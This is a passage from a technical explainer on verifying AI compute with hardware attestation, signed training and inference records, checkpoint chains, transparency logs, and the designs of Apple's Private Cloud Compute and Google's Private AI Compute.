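The GPU's report covers the card's firmware, the matching driver version, and the operating mode. The driver's main code runs on the CPU, so the virtual machine's image has to cover that code. The GPU's report doesn't cover vLLM, the GPU kernels it launches, or the model's weights, so a GPU can give the same measurements whether it runs the declared fine-tuned model or a different one. To identify the program and the weights, the verifier has to use the CPU's report and the dm-verity root digests in the measured configuration.

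The GPU reports also have to come from the GPUs that the virtual machine uses. Otherwise a dishonest operator could combine a good report from its virtual machine with GPU reports from another server. Usually, the measured image checks each GPU itself, sets up an encrypted channel to it and refuses to start the job if a check fails. The verifier then relies on the image's code to do this correctly. On a server with eight GPUs, that code has to check at least eight reports.

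Attestation doesn't slow replies because, according to NVIDIA, it typically happens only once, at start-up. Running in confidential mode reduces throughput slightly throughout the job. In NVIDIA's own tests of a large Qwen model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the reduction was 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text.

### A genuine report about an unknown program

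Like the compromised vendor described earlier, a dishonest operator can publish the measurement of a malicious image as its reference value. A report from a server running that image will then pass every check.

Remote attestation has some use even without reproducible builds, so the subtitle of the FOSDEM talk goes a little too far in calling it "worthless" without them. A measurement that nobody can match to source code still shows whether two servers run the same image and whether the image has changed since last month. An auditor who inspected an image in confidence could also confirm later that it is still in use.

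The Trusted Computing Group considers the case of a government forcing a cloud company to install a compromised build, and concludes that an unexplained hash offers no meaningful protection. It recommends tying each hash to an audit or a published binary. Auditing every program is impossible, so the group suggests that a vendor pay for one careful audit that all its customers can rely on.

### Missing reference values for ordinary servers

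A confidential virtual machine has a fairly short list of reference values because its launch measurement leaves out the host's BIOS, management controller and network cards. A fixed image on a given virtual machine configuration therefore has one expected measurement. But in the example, the operator also claimed that System BIOS 1.8.0 was running. AMD's report gives the versions of the processor's security firmware and microcode, but not of the BIOS. To check the BIOS, the verifier needs a quote from the server's physical TPM and the expected values of its registers.

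Nobody keeps a public database of correct register values. Unmitigated Risk attributes this partly to the number of combinations. With 3 firmware versions, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial file systems, one server model has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid sets of register values, and five server models have 360. A verifier who checks each register separately needs a shorter list, but only where the components don't share a register.

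The combinations would be manageable if manufacturers published each component's measurement. Formats for this exist, including IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft for AMD's reports, but few server makers publish the values. Outsiders also can't reproduce some measurements. Intel keeps the details of Boot Guard's measurements under confidentiality agreements, and Dell adds configuration data to one register in an undocumented format. The same server can even give different values each time it starts, because drivers and devices may load in a different order.

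Verifiers therefore often use the event log, which lists every measurement in the order it entered the registers. In the example with three measurements, the log would contain F, B and K. The verifier repeats the calculation with these entries. If the result is `19…`, the value in the signed quote, nobody has altered, removed or reordered the measurements. The verifier can then compare each entry with a list of approved components. A kernel update changes one entry, so the verifier needs one new reference value instead of a new set of combinations.

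The log's descriptions are less reliable than its digests. The hash usually doesn't cover an entry's label, such as "bootloader from partition 1", so a dishonest operator can rewrite the label without changing the hash. For firmware, the log often gives only a memory address and a size. The verifier must therefore identify each component by its digest, which again requires a reference value.

In practice, organisations start a server they believe to be clean, record its measurements and use those as the reference values. This reveals later changes, but if the manufacturer delivered the server with malicious firmware, that firmware's measurement becomes the expected one. An outside verifier would also have to trust the operator to report the reference values truthfully. The verifier could instead record its own from a separately bought server of the same model with the same firmware versions.

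A verifier can also accept any measurement that a trusted key has signed. AMD's report can include the digest of such a key, so the verifier doesn't need a new reference value for each update. But a verifier who distrusts the operator shouldn't accept the operator's key.

False alarms can be expensive too. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a large AI cluster needs nearly all its parts in order to work, and that one faulty attestation result could condemn hardware worth millions. An operator whose servers often fail the check for harmless reasons will be tempted to loosen the rules, which makes real tampering harder to catch.

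### Why a report from start-up becomes outdated

Suppose the vLLM service started on 1 September with the approved image, and an attacker broke into it through a flaw in vLLM on 10 September. On 20 September, the verifier sends a new nonce and receives a new report. The nonce proves that the report is new, but AMD's launch digest is the same as on 1 September, because the security processor calculated it before the virtual machine began to run.

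A verifier can also compare repeated reports from the same machine. AMD's firmware gives each virtual machine a random report number that lasts for its lifetime, so if that number changes, it means the operator started a different virtual machine or moved the old one to another server. The version fields show whether the host has changed the firmware since the last report.

The operator can limit the problem by restarting the virtual machine regularly. If the image is read-only and the temporary disk is in memory, a restart removes whatever an attacker added, but not the flaw that let the attacker in. The machine also has to reload the weights after each restart.

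To learn what happened after start-up, the verifier needs runtime measurement. Linux has a feature for this, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Before a program runs or a library loads, the kernel hashes the file, adds an entry to a list and extends a TPM register with it. Two entries might look like this, with invented digests:

```
10 6d2e… ima-ng sha256:91c4… /usr/bin/python3
10 f07a… ima-ng sha256:3b58… /var/lib/patch/libfast.so
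```

Each line contains the register number, the digest that went into the register, the format name, the file's digest and its path. The second entry is the kind of library that an operator could keep in `/var`, where dm-verity doesn't check it. IMA would record the library, and the verifier would find that its digest isn't on the approved list.

On Intel's TDX, software can extend one of the runtime registers with the same entries. AMD's report has no such register, so the image has to include a virtual TPM that runs inside the confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the Linux kernel. The launch measurement has to cover that virtual TPM too.

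IMA's rules determine which files it measures. A common set covers programs, libraries, kernel modules and every file that the administrator account reads. A Python script that runs under an ordinary account can be missing from the measurement list, because Python opens it as data. Wider rules would include it, but they also produce long lists of harmless files that the verifier has to recognise. The list also doesn't show when or how often a program ran, because the kernel normally measures a file once and adds a new entry only if the file changes.

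IMA also measures files, not memory. If an attacker loads a malicious library from disk, IMA records an entry that the attacker can't remove from the register, even after taking full control of the kernel. But an attacker who exploits vLLM over the network and changes its functions directly in memory may leave no entry.

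## Tying the evidence to one job

An attestation report describes a machine, but the operator's claim is about a job. The approved server may have run many jobs besides the declared fine-tuning run. The operator may also have fine-tuned the model on another server, with different software, and copied the finished weights to the approved one. The approved server's report would look the same whether it did the fine-tuning or only received the weights.

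Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the company's own version of Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across servers. The launch measurement covers the server's operating system and the Kubernetes software on it, but not the containers, because nobody knows at start-up which ones will arrive later. Two groups of containers on one server therefore have the same attestation, even if one runs vLLM and the other runs something unrelated. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from a US non-profit research organisation, treats the running state as a separate layer of evidence, above the platform and the image.

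*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) explains that remote attestation certifies which software is installed on a device but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards. Researchers who work on small devices call the missing evidence a proof of execution. It ties together the verifier's challenge, the program, its input and its output, and the device issues it only if the program ran to the end. A job record applies the same idea to a training run or an inference request on a server.

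### What a job record contains

| Field | What it fixes | What the operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code digest | The job script | Run a modified script on the approved server |
| Configuration digest | Settings, launch options and random seeds | Train for twice as long as declared |
| Data digest | The exact training files and their order | Add undeclared documents |
| Starting weights | The exact base model | Start from a different model |
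| Final weights | The result of the job | Attach a true record to other weights |
| Machine report | The hardware, firmware and system image | Run the job on an ordinary server |
| Time | When the job ran | Present an old record as a new one |
| Signature | The record's origin and exact contents | Edit any field afterwards |

If the operator held the signing key, it could sign a false record whenever it liked. The key must therefore exist only inside the attested environment:

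1. The confidential virtual machine starts from the approved image and generates a new key pair in its protected memory.
2. It requests a hardware report whose free data field contains H(challenge ‖ job public key).
3. A recording program in the image hashes the script, settings, data and starting weights.
4. The job runs.
5. The recording program hashes the final weights and signs the complete list of digests with the private key.
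6. The private key disappears when the virtual machine shuts down.

The verifier checks the hardware report as before, confirms that it contains the digest of the job's public key, and uses that key to check the signature on the record. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026), a system for certifying datasets, models and software, binds its signing key to an attestation in a similar way. Anyone can check its certificates, even after the protected environment that signed them is gone.

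The job must not be able to reach the recording program or its key. A fine-tuning script can do whatever its account permits, so it might read a poorly protected key and sign a false record, much as a malicious build script could falsify an attestable build. Akkus and Rimac run the job in a container that has no network access and can't change its input files. A separate program hashes the files, and the signing key stays in a small protected program on another machine.

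Their certificates can also contain facts that nobody could measure later, such as where the job ran and how much electricity it used. Both are less certain than the digests. The system estimates location from the cloud provider's information, address databases and network delays, and it estimates energy partly from the chips' published specifications, since a virtual machine may have no access to power sensors. Akkus and Rimac tried twelve examples with an H100 GPU, none of which trained a model. Testing a language model with 135 million parameters on a benchmark took about 65 minutes and produced a 25 KB certificate.

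An operator who controls the host may be able to give the virtual machine a false date, so the time field needs outside evidence. The verifier's challenge sets the earliest possible time, since the hardware can't have signed a report containing the challenge before the verifier chose it. The operator can establish the latest possible time by sending the verifier the record's digest as soon as the job ends.

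### A record for the fine-tuning job

For the operator's fine-tuning run, the record might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "type": "training",
  "challenge": "7be2…",
  "image": "e61c…",
  "script": "2a90…",
  "settings": "d4f7…",
  "data": "58c3…",
  "start_weights": "a15e…",
  "final_weights": "c3a8…",
  "started": "2026-09-14T08:02:11Z",
  "ended": "2026-09-14T19:47:50Z",
  "machine_report": "0f6b…",
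  "signature": "b772…"
}
```

The verifier can check some of these digests on its own. The base model is public, so the verifier can download it and calculate its digest, `a15e…`. The image digest should match a reference value. The final weights should have the same digest as the weights that the vLLM service later loads. This match connects the training job to the service customers use.

The script, settings and data are private, so the verifier can't interpret their digests without the operator's help. An auditor could inspect the files in confidence and confirm that they match the digests. Even if nobody inspects the files now, the operator can't replace them with less incriminating ones in a later dispute.

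The auditor also has to read the script, because the data digest identifies only the files that the recording program hashed. The script might skip half of those files or generate more training examples itself. If the record is correct, it identifies the script, and the auditor can find the lines that do this.

No common format for such training records is widely used. TRACE, a related format, was developed by the company OPAQUE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation took it over in August 2026. A TRACE record combines the runtime environment, software, policies, data classifications and tool use in one signed file. It uses existing standards, including RFC 9334 for the roles of attester and verifier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. Its first version focuses on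 AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. *TRACE v0.1* (2026) labels this version a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways.

### A record for one inference request

Suppose a customer sends a question to the vLLM service and wants evidence of which software answered it. The customer includes a fresh challenge, and the service returns its reply with this record:

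```json
{
  "type": "inference",
  "challenge": "31d0…",
  "image": "e61c…",
  "weights": "c3a8…",
  "settings": "8e25…",
  "request": "f94b…",
  "reply": "60a7…",
  "machine_report": "92bd…",
  "signature": "1cc9…"
}
```

The customer hashes the question and the reply and compares both digests with the record. The weights' digest, `c3a8…`, matches the one from the end of the fine-tuning job. The challenge prevents the operator from reusing a record made for an earlier customer who asked the same question.

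One hardware report from start-up can cover a key that then signs thousands of replies, so each reply needs only a few hashes and one signature. Kiri and colleagues measured a total overhead of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 percent, for their system. But they ran it on a microcontroller board, so the figure is weak evidence of the overhead on a GPU server that answers hundreds of requests at once.

A digest can reveal a short request, because anyone who obtains the record could hash likely questions until one produces `f94b…`. To prevent this, the customer can add a long random value to the request before hashing it and keep the value secret.

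The settings should include the random seed and the other sampling options, since a verifier will need them to recompute the reply later. The verifier also has to confirm that the approved image can't forward requests elsewhere. Otherwise the operator could answer them with a cheaper model on another server, and the approved server would sign the results as if it had produced them.

### Signed logs of everything the job loads

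Developers have tried several ways to connect a job to a machine. The most general is to log everything that enters the protected environment. The scheme mentioned earlier from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* produces such a log and uses a session key to sign whatever the job loads after start-up. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on such logs when the paper appeared.

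With this kind of log, the operator can run any script, but the auditor has to do most of the work. The signatures show that the logged software ran in a particular environment. To find out what the software did, the auditor needs the complete log with all the code and data. According to the paper, checking it could take skilled engineers a long time, especially if a developer designed a job to hide a violation.

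Operators will also hesitate to hand over such logs, which could reveal most of what they know about training models. The paper discusses several compromises:

- The operator keeps the log on site, like the flight recorder in an aircraft, and opens it only after an incident.
- A regulator receives the log after a fixed delay, when its contents are less valuable to competitors.
- A program inside the protected environment checks the log against an agreed rule, and the session key signs a certificate that the job passed.

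The certificate reveals the least, but somebody has to write a program that can recognise a violation in unfamiliar code.

Logging each file as the job loads it produces a short list, but logging every operation on every GPU produces far more data. The paper's rough estimate is 10 operations a second for each GPU, with a 1 KB description of each operation. With 100,000 GPUs, the log would grow by 1 GB a second, or about 86 TB a day.

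Between these extremes, the system can take snapshots of GPU memory at random moments and store only their digests in protected hardware. If an auditor later asks, the operator has to produce the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the job got from one to the next. The operator can't invent the snapshots afterwards, because they have to match the stored digests.

### Signed steps on a controlled platform

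Vandendriessche and colleagues avoid the problem of unfamiliar code by not letting users run any. Their prototype, AIBoMGen, is a training platform that a neutral party could operate. They suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back it. Users submit a model, a dataset and training parameters, and can't log in or upload a script. For each job, the platform does the following:

1. A worker program downloads the input files.
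2. It trains the model in a container with a fixed procedure and collects information about the environment.
3. It hashes the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the trained model and the performance measurements.
4. It puts the digests in a signed record of the step, using in-toto, a framework for documenting how software was produced.
5. It writes and signs a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format, which refers to the in-toto record.

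A verifier can upload the bill of materials to check its signature, or upload a file to see whether its digest matches.

The prototype doesn't use a TEE, so verifiers have to trust the platform and its operator. A single platform key signs all the records, and anyone who stole it could sign false ones. An intruder who broke out of a training container could also interfere with the process. Vandendriessche and colleagues propose keeping the key in a dedicated security device and later running the workers inside a TEE, without changing the record format.

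The platform was tested on one computer with an NVIDIA RTX 3060, a consumer GPU. Creating the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average for training jobs that lasted from 13 to 231 seconds. That is about 3 percent of the shortest job and 0.2 percent of the longest. Creating the record would take longer for a large model, because bigger files take longer to hash. At 1 GB a second, hashing the 554 GB of Kimi K2 would take more than nine minutes, though this would still be a small part of a long training run.

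The bigger limitation is that the platform supports only classification and regression, on tables and images, with TensorFlow. The operator in the example couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model with its own PyTorch script unless the platform's owner had first reviewed and added that procedure. An operator that ran such a platform itself would hold the signing key, so the records would give a suspicious verifier no independent evidence.

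### Keys that only approved software receives

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification from September 2026, sets out a standard procedure for the kind of key release mentioned earlier, in which only approved software can decrypt a model's weights. The company's platform chief, Imran Siddique, told Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that it "protects the model from the customer". The process is:

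1. The builder encrypts the weights and writes a manifest, which identifies them and lists the measurements of approved serving software. The builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it.
2. The serving software on the customer's server asks the key service for a single-use challenge.
3. The server returns a CPU report and, if the manifest requires it, a GPU report. The evidence covers the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key.
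4. The key service checks the evidence and compares the measurement with the manifest.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key so that only the attested software can read it.
6. The software has to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

The key service needs its own trusted copy of the manifest. Otherwise a dishonest customer could write a new manifest that approves modified software, sign it, and send it with the request.

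OPAQUE published a test suite whose 91 checks cover the manifest's signatures, the release of keys, custody while the software runs, and the ancestry of derived models. The checks use artificial certificates instead of the manufacturers' real ones and don't cryptographically verify GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the key service and the serving software in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique's article for the Agentic AI Foundation, reports that the demonstration released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. These results show that the program's logic works, but not that any hardware protects a key.

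OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. A builder would still have to test the machine it plans to use. Siddique also cautions that an approved program can still export the weights if it has a function for doing so. Erasing the key is hard to verify because a Python program can mark a key as deleted while a copy remains in memory.

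A key release shows that approved software was able to load the weights at a certain time. It doesn't show which requests the software processed or what it output, so a verifier who needs that evidence also needs inference records. Confidential AI makes the release somewhat more specific by tying it to the container image and its launch arguments. If an operator starts the same vLLM image with different options, the container gets the encrypted weights but not the key.

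| | Signed logs | Signed platform steps | Key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier trusts | The hardware's maker and the recording program | The platform and its owner | The hardware's maker, the key service and the approved software |
| Jobs it can cover | Any code | Procedures the platform's owner has approved | Approved software that needs the encrypted weights |
| Evidence about the output | Yes, if the log includes the output's digest | Yes | None |
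| If the operator already has the weights | Works | Works only if somebody else runs the platform | Little use, since the operator needs no key |
| Main difficulty | Somebody has to understand the logged code | No custom scripts | The builder has to approve every software update |

Signed logs best suit the operator's fine-tuning job, because the script is its own and the base model is public. Key release better suits a company that licenses its model to a hospital or a bank.

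### Training on many servers

NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs, with encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs in a server. That is enough for the example job, which runs on one server. But developers train the largest models on thousands of servers, and NVIDIA's description doesn't mention protected links between them. The performance figures NVIDIA gives are for inference, not training.

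Suppose the operator trains on 16 such servers, with 128 GPUs in total. After each step, the servers exchange gradients, the calculated corrections to the model's parameters. If the network between the servers is unprotected, someone who controls a switch could alter the gradients and so change the final model. All 16 machine reports would still pass, because each describes only the software on one server.

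The servers therefore need encrypted connections whose keys exist only inside the attested environments. Ordinary software can encrypt the traffic, but it may be too slow for training. Some modern network cards can encrypt up to 800 gigabits a second, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. But using such a card adds it to the trusted computing base, so the verifier also needs evidence about its firmware. The paper reported in April 2025 that NVIDIA's confidential mode worked only within one server and blocked other devices from reading GPU memory directly. Fast training depends on network cards having that access, and according to the paper, NVIDIA might have to change the mode to make confidential computing efficient across servers.

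The record also has to list the members of the group. In one practical arrangement, a coordinating program, itself attested, checks each server's report before admitting the server to the group. The coordinator then gives the servers their connection keys and signs a Merkle root over the 16 reports. A verifier can check any server's report against this root, but has to examine all 16 reports to rule out that any server ran modified software.

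### Linking interrupted runs through checkpoints

A long run rarely keeps the same servers and software from start to finish, because the operator replaces failed machines and installs security updates during training. The operator can therefore divide the run into segments, each with a fixed list of servers and software versions. Whenever the list changes, the operator saves a checkpoint and begins a new segment with its own record.

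For segment i, let s<sub>i</sub> be the digest of the checkpoint at the start and e<sub>i</sub> the digest at the end. The segments fit together if

s<sub>i</sub> = e<sub>i−1</sub>

for every segment after the first. The digest s<sub>1</sub> should identify the declared starting point. Each record should also contain the digest of the previous record, so that the operator can't later substitute a different history that reaches the same checkpoint.

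| Segment | Training steps | Starting digest | Final digest | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–20,000 | `a15e…` | `5d08…` | Nothing yet: servers 1–16 with the original image |
| 2 | 20,000–31,000 | `5d08…` | `b84f…` | Server 17 replaces server 7 |
| 3 | 31,000–50,000 | `b84f…` | `f36a…` | All servers get a new image with a newer GPU driver |

If the operator had secretly trained the model on other servers between segments 2 and 3, segment 3 would start from a digest other than `b84f…`. The verifier would see the break without access to the weights.

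The checkpoint digest has to cover everything that affects the rest of the run: the parameters, the optimizer's state (running averages that determine the size of each correction), the random-number state and the position in the training data. An operator who could change the optimizer's state between segments could influence the model without altering the recorded parameters. In a large run, each server usually saves its own part of the checkpoint, and the recording program can combine the parts in a Merkle tree.

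Crashes complicate the chain. Suppose a server fails at step 26,400 and the last checkpoint was at step 26,000. The run goes back 400 steps and repeats them, perhaps on a different set of servers, so the crash should end one segment and start another. The operator should also report the abandoned 400 steps. If it can leave such attempts out, it can train from the same checkpoint several times with different data and show the verifier only the version it prefers. The chain would be correct for the model the operator delivers but would omit the other attempts.

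If the operator updates the driver on one server at a time without interrupting the job, some servers run the old version and some the new one during the same steps, so a record with a single driver version for the whole group would be false. To avoid this, the operator can pause the job at a checkpoint, update every server and start a new segment, or it can list each server's version separately. Mixed versions also make it harder to re-run the segment, because small numerical differences can depend on which server did which part of the work.

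Current tools only partly support such chains. Akkus and Rimac let a certificate include the certificates of its inputs, so a training record could contain the record of an earlier segment. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatic linking of their records to future work.

### Jobs that nobody declared

Complete records of the declared jobs don't rule out other jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a TEE makes records harder to falsify but doesn't stop a developer from using other software that keeps no records. For example, the operator could finish the declared fine-tuning job, restart the server from an ordinary image and train something else.

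A verifier can look for unexplained time. In a 30-day month, 16 servers have 11,520 server-hours. If the job records account for 9,200 of these, the operator has to explain the remaining 2,320, about 20 percent of the total. Some will be idle time or maintenance. The operator could exaggerate how long the declared jobs took, so the verifier should compare the claimed hours with the amount of work in each record.

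An operator can also describe its jobs falsely. In the paper's example, a developer claims to use 80 percent of its computing capacity to serve customers and 20 percent for training, when in fact the whole data centre is working on one large training run. Inference records would make this claim harder to maintain, because the developer would need enough signed replies to account for 80 percent of the capacity.

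The paper also considers a developer who presents one large run as several smaller, unrelated ones. Checkpoint digests would reveal this if each run started from exactly the weights that the previous one produced. But the developer could slightly change one parameter between runs, giving the weights an entirely different digest. A verifier should therefore require all starting weights to be traced to a public model or an earlier job record, and treat any weights without such an origin as suspect.

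For hardware that limits the number of operations in each run, the paper suggests a similar rule for all data entering the system. Either an auditor would inspect the data and vouch for its digest, or the data would have to reach a minimum age. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the minimum age three months, a developer would need ten consecutive runs to reach 10<sup>27</sup>, and the nine waits between them would take at least 27 months.

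The paper proposes counting the operations behind a result by having each accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) attach a running list to the data it sends. The list records every accelerator that could have influenced the data and how much work each had done. Suppose GPU 1 has done 500 units of work and receives data from GPU 2, which has done 300. GPU 1's list then totals 800. If GPU 2 later sends more data after 450 units, GPU 1 replaces the 300 with 450 to avoid counting the earlier work twice, and the total becomes 950. For a million accelerators, the list would take up about 30 MB. An undeclared accelerator would appear on the list as soon as its results entered the declared job. But the scheme needs a trusted component on the data path of every accelerator, which today's servers don't have.

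These checks apply only to servers the verifier knows about. An operator with a second, secret data centre can run an undeclared job there, and the records from the first will still be complete.

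## Publishing the expected values so that outsiders can check

Suppose an operator publishes the reference value for its vLLM image on its website. It could show a regulator `e61c…`, the value for the approved image, and show a hospital `77b0…`, the value for a version that also copies every request to another server. If it sends each party's requests to a server running the matching image, both attestation checks pass. The operator could also edit the page later, so a verifier examining a job record a year afterwards couldn't tell which value the page listed when the job ran.

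Reference values therefore have to be the same for everyone and stay available. The usual solution is a transparency log, a public list that its keeper can add to but can't secretly change. Websites' security certificates already depend on such logs through Certificate Transparency, which *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* describes as the standard way to monitor those certificates. In a log for AI software, each entry would contain the measurement of one release.

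### How a log proves that it has only grown

Suppose the log has six entries, one for each release of the operator's image. The keeper hashes each entry, which gives L<sub>1</sub> to L<sub>6</sub>, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree:

```
               R6
             /    \
           R4      h56
         /    \    /  \
      h12    h34  L5   L6
      /  \   /  \
     L1  L2 L3  L4
```

Here h<sub>12</sub> = H(L<sub>1</sub> ‖ L<sub>2</sub>), and h<sub>34</sub> and h<sub>56</sub> are computed the same way. The root was R<sub>4</sub> = H(h<sub>12</sub> ‖ h<sub>34</sub>) when the log had four entries, and it is now R<sub>6</sub> = H(R<sub>4</sub> ‖ h<sub>56</sub>). The keeper signs each new root together with the number of entries.

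An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log. It works like the earlier check on file D. For release 3, the keeper sends L<sub>4</sub>, h<sub>12</sub> and h<sub>56</sub>, and the customer's software combines them with the entry to recalculate R<sub>6</sub>.

A consistency proof shows that nobody has changed or removed the old entries. A verifier who saved R<sub>4</sub> last month receives one digest, h<sub>56</sub>, calculates H(R<sub>4</sub> ‖ h<sub>56</sub>) and compares the result with R<sub>6</sub>. If the keeper had replaced release 2 since then, the left half of the tree would have a different digest, R<sub>4</sub>*, and the new root would be H(R<sub>4</sub>* ‖ h<sub>56</sub>). To pass the check, the keeper would have to find a value x for which H(R<sub>4</sub> ‖ x) equals that root, which would be a hash collision.

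The proof is longer if the old root isn't part of the new tree. A verifier who saved the root of the first three entries, R<sub>3</sub> = H(h<sub>12</sub> ‖ L<sub>3</sub>), needs h<sub>12</sub>, L<sub>3</sub>, L<sub>4</sub> and h<sub>56</sub>. The verifier checks that the first two reproduce R<sub>3</sub> and that all four produce R<sub>6</sub>. Even for a log with a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 digests.

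Neither proof stops the keeper from running two logs, one with `e61c…` for the regulator and one with `77b0…` for the hospital. Each log would pass its own consistency and inclusion proofs. The regulator and the hospital can detect the deception only by comparing their signed roots. If both roots cover six entries but differ, the two signatures prove that the keeper cheated. If one log is longer, the keeper can't produce a consistency proof between the two roots. Some logs make this comparison routine by using witnesses, independent parties who check each new root and add their own signatures. A customer's software can then refuse any root that too few witnesses have signed.

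### What monitors have to do

The operator could also add `77b0…` openly, as release 7 in the one log that everybody sees, and customers' software would accept it. Customers normally check only the entry for the server they are using, so somebody else has to examine the rest. These parties are called monitors, and each should:

1. Fetch the latest signed root regularly and demand a consistency proof from the previous one.
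2. Download every new entry and recalculate the root, so that no entry stays hidden.
3. Obtain the image behind each new measurement and rebuild it from source, or at least inspect it.
4. Compare roots with other monitors and with customers.
5. Report publicly any entry that the operator can't explain or won't supply an image for.

The third step takes the most work and depends on the operator's cooperation. If the operator publishes only digests, a monitor can count the releases and see when they appeared, but can't find out what they do. The log may still deter an operator who fears exposure, because the entry for a malicious release is permanent and somebody may obtain the image later.

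### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too demanding for the models on the device. Its original servers use Apple's own chips, which include a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

1. Apple adds the measurements of each software release to a public transparency log.
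2. When a server starts, its Secure Enclave loads a trust cache, a signed list of all the code that may run on that server. Nobody can change the list while the server is running.
3. The server produces an attestation, which ties its measurements to a public key.
4. A user's device receives a selection of servers from a load balancer, a program that distributes requests. The device checks each server's certificate and looks for its measurements in the log.
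5. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

The device checks the server's software before sending any data, so users don't have to do anything. A server running unlogged software can't decrypt anything the device sends.

PCC takes the strict approach to most of the gaps in immutable images described earlier. Its servers block the memory settings that a program needs to compile new code while it runs. They have no remote login, debugger or general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine.

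Apple also tries to prevent the kind of targeting used against the hospital in the example. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and the load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user. An attacker who controlled one server would therefore struggle to direct a particular person's requests to it.

### Inspecting Apple's software without rebuilding it

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. The measurement is already in the log by then, so Apple can't substitute a cleaner image. But a release could handle requests for almost three months before outsiders can examine it.

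Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a set of tools called the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, download and start a release, send requests to demonstration models, and modify or debug the software. Ordinary programs run exactly as they do on a real server, but Apple adapted the kernel and boot process to work in a virtual machine, so tests of those parts are weaker evidence about the real servers.

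Apple has published only part of the source code, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program that enforces the log check on users' devices, and the filter for outgoing logs. The transparency framework paper calls this code open source, but Apple provides it under a limited-use licence. Without the rest of the source, nobody outside Apple can rebuild an image and compare it with the log. Tinfoil says anyone can do this with its system image.

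PCC therefore gives strong evidence that a server runs a particular published binary, but outsiders can't confirm which source code produced it. A researcher who suspects a back door has to look for it in the machine code. This is slower than reading source code, but the machine code also contains anything that a compromised compiler or build server added.

Outside researchers have reported serious flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists one, published on 18 May 2026, that affected every Private Cloud Compute release before 5E290.3. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, an attacker may have been able to write files with full administrator rights while a server started, and to redirect data about AI requests to an outside server. The researcher who reported the flaw received $150,000, which matches the maximum in Apple's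 original bounty table for attacks from a privileged network position. The affected releases would still have passed the log check.

### Apple's software on Google's servers

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending PCC to Google Cloud. The new servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to run in parallel.

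According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple doesn't rely on confidential virtual machines alone, because a malicious host may still learn secrets indirectly, for example from timing. Apple therefore includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base and says that outsiders will be able to inspect them too. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack for this purpose.

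For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' hardware. An attacker who stole a signing key from an Intel processor, for example, would still need to defeat the second vendor's check. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet.

As of June, Apple had only promised some of this. It said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, publish all the binaries, and update its security guide later in the year. ConductAtlas' *Change record CA-C-003520* (2026) dates a revision of the guide to 7 July, but the topic list that ConductAtlas reproduces includes no chapter on Google Cloud and still refers to custom-built server hardware.

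Two other topics on that list matter to verifiers. Settings and downloaded assets can change a server's behaviour between restarts, so a verifier needs to know which of them the attestation covers. Some servers also check one another's attestations on the device's behalf, so the device relies on the first server's software to make the check properly.

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that didn't bind Apple. Google couldn't comply simply by installing a modified image, because Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. However, Google would still have physical access to the servers, so the software checks are only a partial answer.

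### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models for features on users' devices. Requests enter through servers with AMD's TEE, and the models run on TPUs, Google's in-house AI chips. Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (November 2025) says that Google publishes digests of the application binaries in a public ledger before the binaries handle any traffic. But at that time Google checked its servers against internal reference values and had only planned to let outsiders inspect the attestation evidence. An outsider could therefore read the list of digests but couldn't confirm that a server was running one of the listed binaries.

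The device's own check was also less direct than Apple's. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security firm NCC Group, describe three steps:

1. The device encrypts its data so that only a system with access to a certain private key can read it. The matching public key is built into the device's software or settings.
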